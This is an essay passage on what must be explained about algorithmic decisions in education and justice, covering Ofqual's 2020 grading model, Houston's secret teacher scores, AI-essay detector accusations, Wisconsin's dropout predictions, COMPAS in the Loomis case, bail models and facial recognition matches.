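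The hospital has more time and can examine the whole model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions to ask about a clinical AI tool, including what decision it changes, whether its developers studied similar patients, and exactly what it predicts. Asking the last question could have revealed that the pneumonia models predicted death after treatment. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends combining explanations of the whole model with measures of how fairly it treats different groups. Both approaches can find faults before anyone is harmed, but neither replaces a trial on the hospital's own patients.

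A hospital appoints a doctor on her qualifications and record, without asking for a list of the patterns she relies on. It can expect her to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, because her training covered what happens to patients without treatment. The pneumonia models were trained only on records of patients who had been treated. Where records can mislead in this way, a hospital has good reason to insist on a model whose patterns its doctors can read and correct. It has less reason to insist on this for a model that reads scans, if biopsies soon show whether the model was right and the hospital keeps checking its results.

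## What must be explained when a model judges students or teachers?

Judgements of students and teachers are harder to check than a model's reading of a scan, which a biopsy can confirm or refute. No test can show what grade a student would have earned in an exam she never sat, and experts disagree about how to measure good teaching. People who want to dispute such judgements usually have to challenge the process that produced them, so they depend heavily on what the school or exam board tells them about it.

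### Grades for exams nobody sat

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid-19. These included A levels, which English students usually take at 18 and which universities use to select applicants. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes how the exam boards produced grades without them. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers in each subject for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students. A statistical model then predicted how many of each grade the school's students would have earned, and the boards gave out those grades in order of rank. The grades that teachers proposed were used only for small classes.

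The model started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Let c be the share of past students at the school who reached a certain grade. Let p be the share that national patterns would predict for those past students from their earlier exams, and q the share predicted for this year's students. If everyone's earlier results are known, the school's predicted share is

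c + (q − p)

In a worked example from Ofqual, the figures for A*, the top grade, are 6.7, 5.2 and 6.5 per cent, so the prediction is 8.0 per cent. At that rate, a class of 31 would get two or three A*s. If four of the students were outstanding, at least one would get a lower grade, however well that student would have done in the exam.

The boards lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, according to Schools Week's *A level results 2020 top grades up by 2.4 percentage points* (2020). They lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three. They raised only about 2.3 per cent, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Ofqual intervened because the teachers' grades would have increased the share of results at B or above from 51.1 to 65 per cent in one year, and students with strict teachers would have lost out to students with generous ones.

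Ofqual publicly explained how its model worked, so secrecy was not the problem. It had made ease of explanation one of its criteria for choosing a model. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), it pointed schools to a film and a factsheet and promised precise details on results day. It then published a report containing the formulas and worked examples. In Creel's terms, the procedure had functional transparency, because anyone could learn the rules that turned inputs into grades.

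But those rules could explain a student's grade without referring to anything she wrote. A student whose teachers had proposed an A* might receive an A because few past students at her school had earned an A* and her teachers had ranked three classmates above her. Her own earlier exam results counted only towards the prediction for the whole class. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file from a freedom of information request, includes an email objecting that students would be judged "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit".

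An examiner who gives a disappointing mark can point to the answers that lost marks, and a second examiner can re-mark the script. In 2020 there were no scripts to check. Ofqual found that, assuming the teachers' rankings were right, the model's predictions matched students' real grades in earlier years about as often as ordinary examiners agree with a senior examiner. The model may therefore have been about as accurate as normal marking, but nobody could correct its mistakes by looking at a student's work. Ofqual could justify limiting the number of A*s across the country, but that did not justify giving a particular student an A instead of an A*.

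Under the published rules, if a school had very few students in a subject, the model also relied more on the teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. A student's result could therefore depend on how many others at her school had chosen the same subject.

On 17 August, Ofqual announced that students would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020*, 2020). A student could at least ask her teacher which pieces of work had led to the teacher's grade. But the change does not prove that students found their teachers' judgements easier to understand, since it could not lower anyone's grade.

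### Houston's secret scores

The Houston school district used a model to judge teachers between 2011 and 2015. Its "value-added" scores compared the growth in a teacher's students' test results with the state average. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains that a private company, SAS, calculated the scores with its own software. Dividing a teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index that determined her rating. Anyone below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. The teachers' expert pointed out that −1.99 and −2.01 led to different ratings, although there was no meaningful difference between them.

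The district wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and 20 to 25 per cent of them left in each of three school years. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. A typing error or a software fault could have produced a wrong score, and the district admitted that mistakes could happen. It also told teachers that correcting a single score would require paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. A teacher who wanted to check her own score therefore needed the data behind all the others. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even though he had much more access to the code than any teacher.

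Under the law that applied in Texas, a school district that dismisses a teacher has to give the cause in enough detail for her to show any error. The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, and an appeal court ruled that the controllers should have had the chance to test them independently. The Houston court held that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. It rejected the district's attempt to end this claim before trial, but it did not want to make SAS reveal its secrets. It said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of basing such decisions on secret algorithms.

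This reasoning requires a model to be interpretable in the sense that its scores can be reproduced. The court counted a score as accurate if SAS had used the right data, followed its own method and run working software. In Creel's terms, teachers needed structural and run transparency, meaning knowledge of how the code worked and what it had done with their data, but they did not need to be able to do the calculation themselves. A neural network could meet this standard if an independent expert could rerun it on the full data, but even a three-line formula with secret data would fail.

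The standard is also narrow, since a teacher could confirm that SAS had calculated her score correctly and still have good reason to think it unfair. The district won on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

A principal who criticised a teacher's lessons would have to answer different questions. Texas law lets a teacher facing dismissal hear the evidence and cross-examine witnesses, so the teacher could ask which lessons were poor and what was wrong with them. The principal might be mistaken about what had influenced her own opinion, but a colleague who had watched the same lessons could contradict the principal. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their lesson ratings with the value-added scores, which the district denied. If the allegation was true, the principal's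 opinion was not an independent check on the model.

The case was settled in October 2017. *Federal Suit Settlement* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces the union's press release, which says the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

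### Accused by a detector

Students accused of using AI to write their essays can face the same difficulty as the Houston teachers. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. According to the judge's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the detection service Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100 per cent, and his professor concluded that AI had produced it. The professor also reported that Newby denied this but said he had used Grammarly, a writing program. Newsday reports that the essay was considered "too advanced" for a first-year student.

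Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance that AI had written it at 0 per cent. The university still ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The official who made that decision also rejected his appeal, saying only that the professor's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards.

In January 2026 Marber annulled the finding. The professor had weakened his own accusation by advising Newby to write back that the essay was not AI-written. The university had also ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and let the same official decide the appeal. Marber did not rule on whether AI detectors are reliable. In another case, Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for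 allegedly AI-generated work.

Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, compares AI detectors with the plagiarism software he spent a decade building. If a student had copied a paragraph, the plagiarism software could show the original, and a hearing could compare the two. An AI detector gives a number, with no source to compare. Goldbach cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written 61 per cent of 91 essays by people whose first language was not English.

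Explaining the score would be of limited use to Newby. A tool like LIME could highlight, perhaps faithfully, the sentences that raised it. But learning that a sentence resembles AI writing would not give him a fact to disprove, because people write such sentences too. He would need to know how often the detector wrongly flags students like him, and he would need a chance to offer other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay.

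A teacher who suspects a student without using software owes him the same opportunity. The teacher's impression that an essay is "too advanced" for the student is no better as evidence than an unexplained score, especially when a tutor has helped. New York State courts usually defer to a university's professional judgement, but only if the university follows its own procedures. Those procedures matter most when neither the teacher's judgement nor the software's output can prove who wrote the essay.

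### Who will drop out of school?

A student is less likely to contest a prediction that she may drop out, because it is supposed to bring her help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score estimating each middle-grade student's chance of finishing high school on time. The models combined many decision trees and used more than 40 facts about students, their schools and their districts.

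Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students who had received risk scores in eighth grade, at around age 13 or 14. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

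The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly alike, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to the label and any help that followed. The high-risk label appeared to raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the system may have helped or had no effect.

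Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one on all the data and one on only the data about schools and districts. They used each model to select the 11 per cent of students with the highest predicted risk. Of the students selected with the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those selected with the school-level model. They argue that help that raises a student's chances by about 5 points would do as much good in either group, since students in neither group were close to certain to graduate. Perdomo called the school-level approach "much more actionable" (The Markup, 2023). A state can reduce class sizes or repair buildings for a whole school, but not for one student.

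This argument assumes that help works about equally well for all students who are not almost certain to graduate. If help works best for the students in most trouble, the individual scores would be more valuable. The school-level model also misses struggling students in successful schools. Ten per cent of the students in the test data went unflagged even though the full model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions to places unlike Wisconsin, where poverty and low graduation rates are concentrated in a few urban districts.

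Alongside each student's score, Wisconsin's dropout early warning dashboard rated the student's risk on attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* says that anyone who missed more than 20 days was rated high risk on attendance. A school counsellor could easily mistake this rating for an explanation of the score, but it came from a fixed cut-off and did not show how much attendance had affected the model's score. The rating might still be useful, since missing 20 days of school is a good reason to talk to a student, but the counsellor could get the same information from the attendance register.

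A faithful explanation might be less useful to the counsellor. If a student's score was low mainly because of her school, the counsellor could do little about it, although the state could. People would expect a teacher who worries that a student will drop out to say what she has noticed, and she can ask why the student is missing lessons. The answer may be a job or a sick parent, which the state's records would not show. That conversation is probably more useful for planning help than a breakdown of the score. An explanation matters more if the label changes how teachers treat the student, because the student then has a reason to dispute the label.

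### Three claims to test

The specified claims for education differ with the decision as well as the person:

| Person | Question | Use of the answer | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who appeals | What in my own work or record led to this result? | Correcting a mistake or asking for a new judgement | Students find planted errors that changed their results, and an independent examiner can judge the same evidence |
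| Teacher who plans help | What does this student need that we can provide? | Choosing between, for example, tutoring, help with attendance and changes to the whole school | More students graduate when teachers see the explanation than when they see only the risk label |
| Authority that audits | Are the scores calculated correctly, and for whom are they wrong? | Correcting, restricting or withdrawing the system | An independent team reproduces the scores and finds planted faults in the data and code |

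To make the first claim true of the 2020 grades, the exam boards would have had to let students see the ranking and the work behind it, and ask someone else to judge that work. More documentation could not have made it true. Letting students challenge the rankings would have been slow, and teachers might have disliked it, but it would have given the people hearing an appeal something to examine.

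Wisconsin could not have tested the second claim properly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. Without those records, researchers cannot tell whether an explanation led a school to choose better help. The department paused the system in October 2023 to look for tools that would better serve staff and students.

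The third claim is the easiest to meet, even for a complicated model. The Wisconsin department gave Perdomo and colleagues its data and models, and they found a flaw by comparing scores with outcomes, without having to follow the calculations inside the model. Among students with a real graduation rate of 80 per cent, white students had scores of around 35 out of 100 and non-white students around 60. Because a lower score meant higher predicted risk, a school that offered help in order of predicted risk would have reached white students before equally vulnerable non-white students. Houston's district could have allowed similar checks by requiring SAS, in its contract, to let an independent expert rerun the scores.

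## What must police and courts be able to explain about a risk score or a match?

When police stop someone in the street, American law requires the officer to be able to explain the stop afterwards, because the person gets no hearing first. A teacher facing dismissal in Texas, by contrast, can hear the evidence against her beforehand. Police and courts now also act on computer matches and risk scores, which can be much harder to explain.

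### Specific and articulable facts

The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard for police stops in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). According to Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio*, Cleveland detective Martin McFadden watched two men walk past a jeweller's window about a dozen times and then talk to a third man. He suspected they were planning a robbery, stopped them and found guns. The Court held that an officer may briefly stop someone without probable cause, the stronger grounds required for an arrest, if he has more than a hunch and can point to "specific and articulable facts" that make it reasonable to suspect a crime.

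The law requires an officer to give facts that a judge can weigh, but not to know what caused his suspicion. McFadden testified that he couldn't say exactly what had first drawn his attention to the men. A judge could still ask whether two men waiting for a friend might have behaved in the way he described.

### Is an accurate prediction enough for a search?

Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a "Contraband Detector", a program that uses more than a hundred variables to find homes with illegal weapons and displays only an address. It is right 80 per cent of the time. The police ask a judge for a warrant to search a flat, and their only evidence is the program's record of accuracy. If probable cause meant only a high probability, the judge should sign the warrant.

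Brennan-Marquez argues that probable cause also requires plausibility, meaning an explanation of why the known facts point to a crime. A conclusion can be plausible or probable without being both. A lanky 18-year-old with heart palpitations may reasonably wonder whether he has Marfan's syndrome, a rare tissue disorder, because it would explain his symptoms and his build, even though he probably doesn't have it. With the Contraband Detector, the flat probably contains a weapon, but nobody can say what about the flat suggests one.

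An explanation lets the judge compare the police theory with the most plausible innocent account. If the officers said the tenant had bought gun parts under three names, she could ask whether he might be a licensed collector. She could also find out whether the suspicion depended on his religion or his membership of a political group, which would trouble a court however accurate the prediction was. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, notes that courts have consistently found bare statistics produced by people to be too weakly tied to the individual. Berman thinks AI makes the question worth reopening, because its predictions will be more accurate and therefore more tempting to use.

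Brennan-Marquez would let the police count a program's output as one fact among others, like a drug dog's alert, provided that people can understand it. The dog is an awkward example for him because nobody can trace how it recognises cocaine, and in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the Supreme Court accepted good results in training or certification as a reason to trust an alert. But everyone knows what an alert is supposed to indicate, so a driver can respond to it, for example by saying that a passenger had drugs in the car the day before. The tenant can't respond in this way because he doesn't know what he would have to answer.

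A published reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), accepts that probable cause involves explanation but objects that the imaginary device hides flaws in the argument about machines. The device does make the choice starker than necessary, because a real program could list the facts behind each address and officers could check them before going to the judge.

### Eric Loomis's score

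Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS risk scores, all of them high. It warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The judge still told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and cited the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

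Loomis argued that using his risk score at sentencing violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, partly because he could not check the score's accuracy. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he could see his scores and check 21 questions and answers about his record, such as an entry that he had 12 earlier arrests. The trial judge had seen no more of the assessment than Loomis had.

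Checking the entries could reveal a mistaken arrest, but not a mistake in how the formula used the entries. Loomis also objected that the scores took account of his sex. He contended that COMPAS treated being male as a cause of crime, while the state said that it only compared him with other men. The court approved the use of gender because it improved accuracy, without establishing which side was right about how COMPAS used it.

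The justices allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and every report with a COMPAS score must warn them that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
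- the scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

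These warnings are sensible, but a judge who reads them still doesn't know how far to discount a score of 8, or for which defendants. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. Yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

The ruling also relied on the trial judge's later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He had good reason to deny that the score influenced him, and people are often wrong about what influenced their decisions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 per cent, perhaps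 because judges expected less blame if a released defendant turned violent. Loomis's judge had a score rather than a recommendation, so it may have affected him less, but his statement alone can't establish that it had no effect.

### Was the secret worth keeping?

Loomis could not examine the COMPAS formula because a company kept it secret, not because it was complicated. A court can order disclosure and limit who sees the formula, as EU law allows for credit scores, but it cannot make a huge network easy to follow. COMPAS's defenders therefore needed some reason to think that its secret formula predicted better than a public one. Researchers could test this because ProPublica had published scores and later arrests for defendants in Broward County, Florida.

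Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

R = (share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At the setting they used, 0.005, a rule has to correct at least one case in 200 to earn its place. The program does not try every list. It discards an unfinished list, along with every possible way of completing it, once it can prove that none of them would beat the best list found so far. When no candidates remain, it has proved that the winner is the best list on the training data that those conditions can make. Without such a proof, a poor result might only mean that nobody had searched hard enough for a good simple model.

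The three-rule list that Rudin cites against COMPAS came from this program. The list was right on 66.5 per cent of held-back cases, and COMPAS on 66.0 per cent. When the program could use only age and prior offences, the best list it found was even shorter and about as accurate. The shorter list predicts a new offence within two years for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. A 24-year-old man with two prior offences can see that the prediction will change when he turns 25, and his lawyer can ask why that should matter so much.

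Using a simple model did not remove the racial disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, both the rule list and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 recorded crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. With the rule list, anyone can see how age and criminal record produce the disparity, and argue about whether heavier policing produced the longer records. Angelino and colleagues say that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model much more easily, but they do not say that their lists are fair.

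### Untrained people and two facts

According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed people recruited online short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The descriptions gave seven facts, whereas COMPAS uses 137. The participants' pooled answers were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65.2 per cent, which is not a significant difference. A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that the more complicated models the two researchers tried were no more accurate than this simple one.

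None of these results is impressive. About 48 per cent of the defendants reoffended, so someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 52 per cent of the time.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy for people, because participants learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do. When they repeated the experiment under its original conditions, they got almost the same result. People were right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. They then asked for predictions of arrest for violent crime. Only 11 per cent of defendants were later arrested for one, and COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People who got no feedback were right 60 per cent of the time, because they overestimated the risk despite being told how rare such arrests were.

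The 89 per cent accuracy overstates how well COMPAS predicts violence, since predicting no violence for anyone would be just as accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and models ranked offenders by risk. For one group of offenders, they added ten facts about matters such as work and drinking. The half of the group that participants considered riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74 per cent for an existing risk tool and 80 per cent for the researchers' own model.

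This is a good argument against abandoning risk tools for unaided judgement. It is a much weaker argument for secret or complicated tools, because the researchers' own model was a logistic regression whose weights a court could publish. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of models that predict reoffending, found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods such as random forests. The researchers' model did rank people better when it had the extra facts, which suggests that age and previous convictions are not always enough.

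### New York's judges against a model

The strongest evidence for using a complicated model comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained boosted decision trees to predict this from age, the current charge and the criminal record. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed court.

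A fair comparison between a model and judges has to deal with the defendants whom judges jailed, because no one knows what they would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that chance largely decided which judge heard a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. A model can match the strict judge's jailing rate by picking ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done.

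The stricter judges jailed defendants at a rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges, and cut missed hearings by 18.7 per cent. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same cut with a rate only 6.3 points higher than the lenient judges' rate. Many of the extra defendants they jailed were low-risk.

If the model ranked everyone, the court would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how often those people would have missed hearings. They did this using released defendants with similar records, much as Jung's team did. They estimated that the court could cut missed hearings by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without more missed hearings. It could also reduce the share of black and Hispanic people in jail at the same time. These estimates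 would be too high if judges had noticed signs of risk that the files did not record, but the results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about such signs.

In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. A rule that released defendants in order, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to release, did much better than the judges themselves. This suggests that whatever made a judge depart from the usual pattern, whether her mood or something she noticed, such as a defendant's appearance, mostly made her decision worse.

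The boosted trees improved on the judges by 25 per cent more than a logistic regression would have, which counts against Rudin's argument. In a city the size of New York, that difference could keep many people out of jail. But the logistic regression also beat the judges, and it is only one kind of readable model. An additive model with curves, like the one for pneumonia, might recover some of the difference. Jung's two-factor rule lost almost nothing in another city, so how much a simple model loses seems to depend on the place and the data.

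### A right to a glass box?

The law professor Brandon Garrett and Rudin argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that defendants should have a right to interpretable AI, and that the government should have to justify any exception. They point out that criminal justice records contain many errors, which defence lawyers can find only if they can see how a system uses the records. They also argue that courts would not lose accuracy by using interpretable systems. The Broward County results support this claim, but the New York results partly contradict it.

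Zerilli and colleagues object that giving up accuracy for transparency does harm. Their argument is stronger for bail than for sentencing because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a bail decision depends on a narrow prediction, while a sentence also has to reflect matters such as deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even for bail, a defendant needs to be able to find a mistake in his own file. Placing the burden on the government seems right, provided the government can meet it by showing a substantial gain over the best readable model on local data. Nobody had shown any gain in Loomis's case.

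### When the computer finds a face

A facial recognition program helps identify someone in a record of a past event, such as a shop's security video. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the program searches a database for the photographs whose numbers are closest to those of the face in the video. Complex networks do best with images, so there may be no equally accurate program whose workings people can follow.

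If police search for a thief with a face recognition program and it returns an innocent man's photograph, he needs to know how often the program returns the wrong person. An explanation of how the network works would help him little. The number of false matches depends on the size of the database as well as the quality of the picture. If the program wrongly matches one pair of photographs in 100,000 and the police search a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches. If the program also finds the thief's photograph, he is one of about 11 candidates. Otherwise, all the candidates are innocent.

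More evidence helps only if it is independent of the match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition program matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. Before the arrest, a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out of a set of photographs. Her choice added very little, because the program had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by that kind of line-up.

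In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence details of the program behind a match, including its error rates. In August 2025 the committee that drafts rules for the US federal courts published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine output that a party offers without an expert. A prosecutor would have to show that the program works reliably on pictures like the one in the case, but would not have to explain every number in the network. The federal rules of evidence do not govern warrants, bail or sentencing, so Rule 707 would not cover a risk score like Loomis's.

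Police can check a match against other evidence, such as phone records or a receipt, which may prove that Williams was somewhere else. A court cannot check a risk score this way, because nothing can prove that a man held in jail would have come to court. A readable model therefore matters more when the score itself supports the decision than when detectives only use a match to decide where to look.

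### Claims for the courtroom and the police station

The specified claims combine questions about the tool with questions about the other evidence:

| Person or body | Question | Use of the answer | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Which recorded facts produced my score, or what apart from the match links me to the crime? | Correcting the record or disputing the identification | Defence lawyers find nearly all the errors and false matches that researchers plant in practice files |
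| Judge | How often is this tool wrong in cases like this one, and what does it leave out? | Deciding how much weight to give it | Judges with the answer give less weight to planted bad scores, and no less to sound ones |
| Police force | What independent evidence do we have? | Deciding whether to investigate further, stop someone or make an arrest | Officers reject planted false matches before they ask for a warrant |

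COMPAS as Loomis encountered it would fail the defendant's test if the error were in the formula, though he could have found a wrong entry about his arrests. The two-feature rule list would probably pass, because a lawyer can apply it to a corrected record in seconds.

A readable rule isn't enough to support the judge's claim. Someone who reads the list can't tell that its predictions are wrong about a third of the time, or that it ignores an offender's new job. Wisconsin could have tested COMPAS on its own offenders and supplied the error rate, even without seeing the formula. It's uncertain whether judges would use such a figure well, since the participants in Lin's experiment ignored the rate of violent crime they had been told.

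A police force could meet its claim with a network that nobody can interpret. Officers would have to treat a match as they would an anonymous tip, and write down what else they had found before asking for a warrant. The judge could then assess those facts as a court assesses what McFadden saw outside the jeweller's shop.
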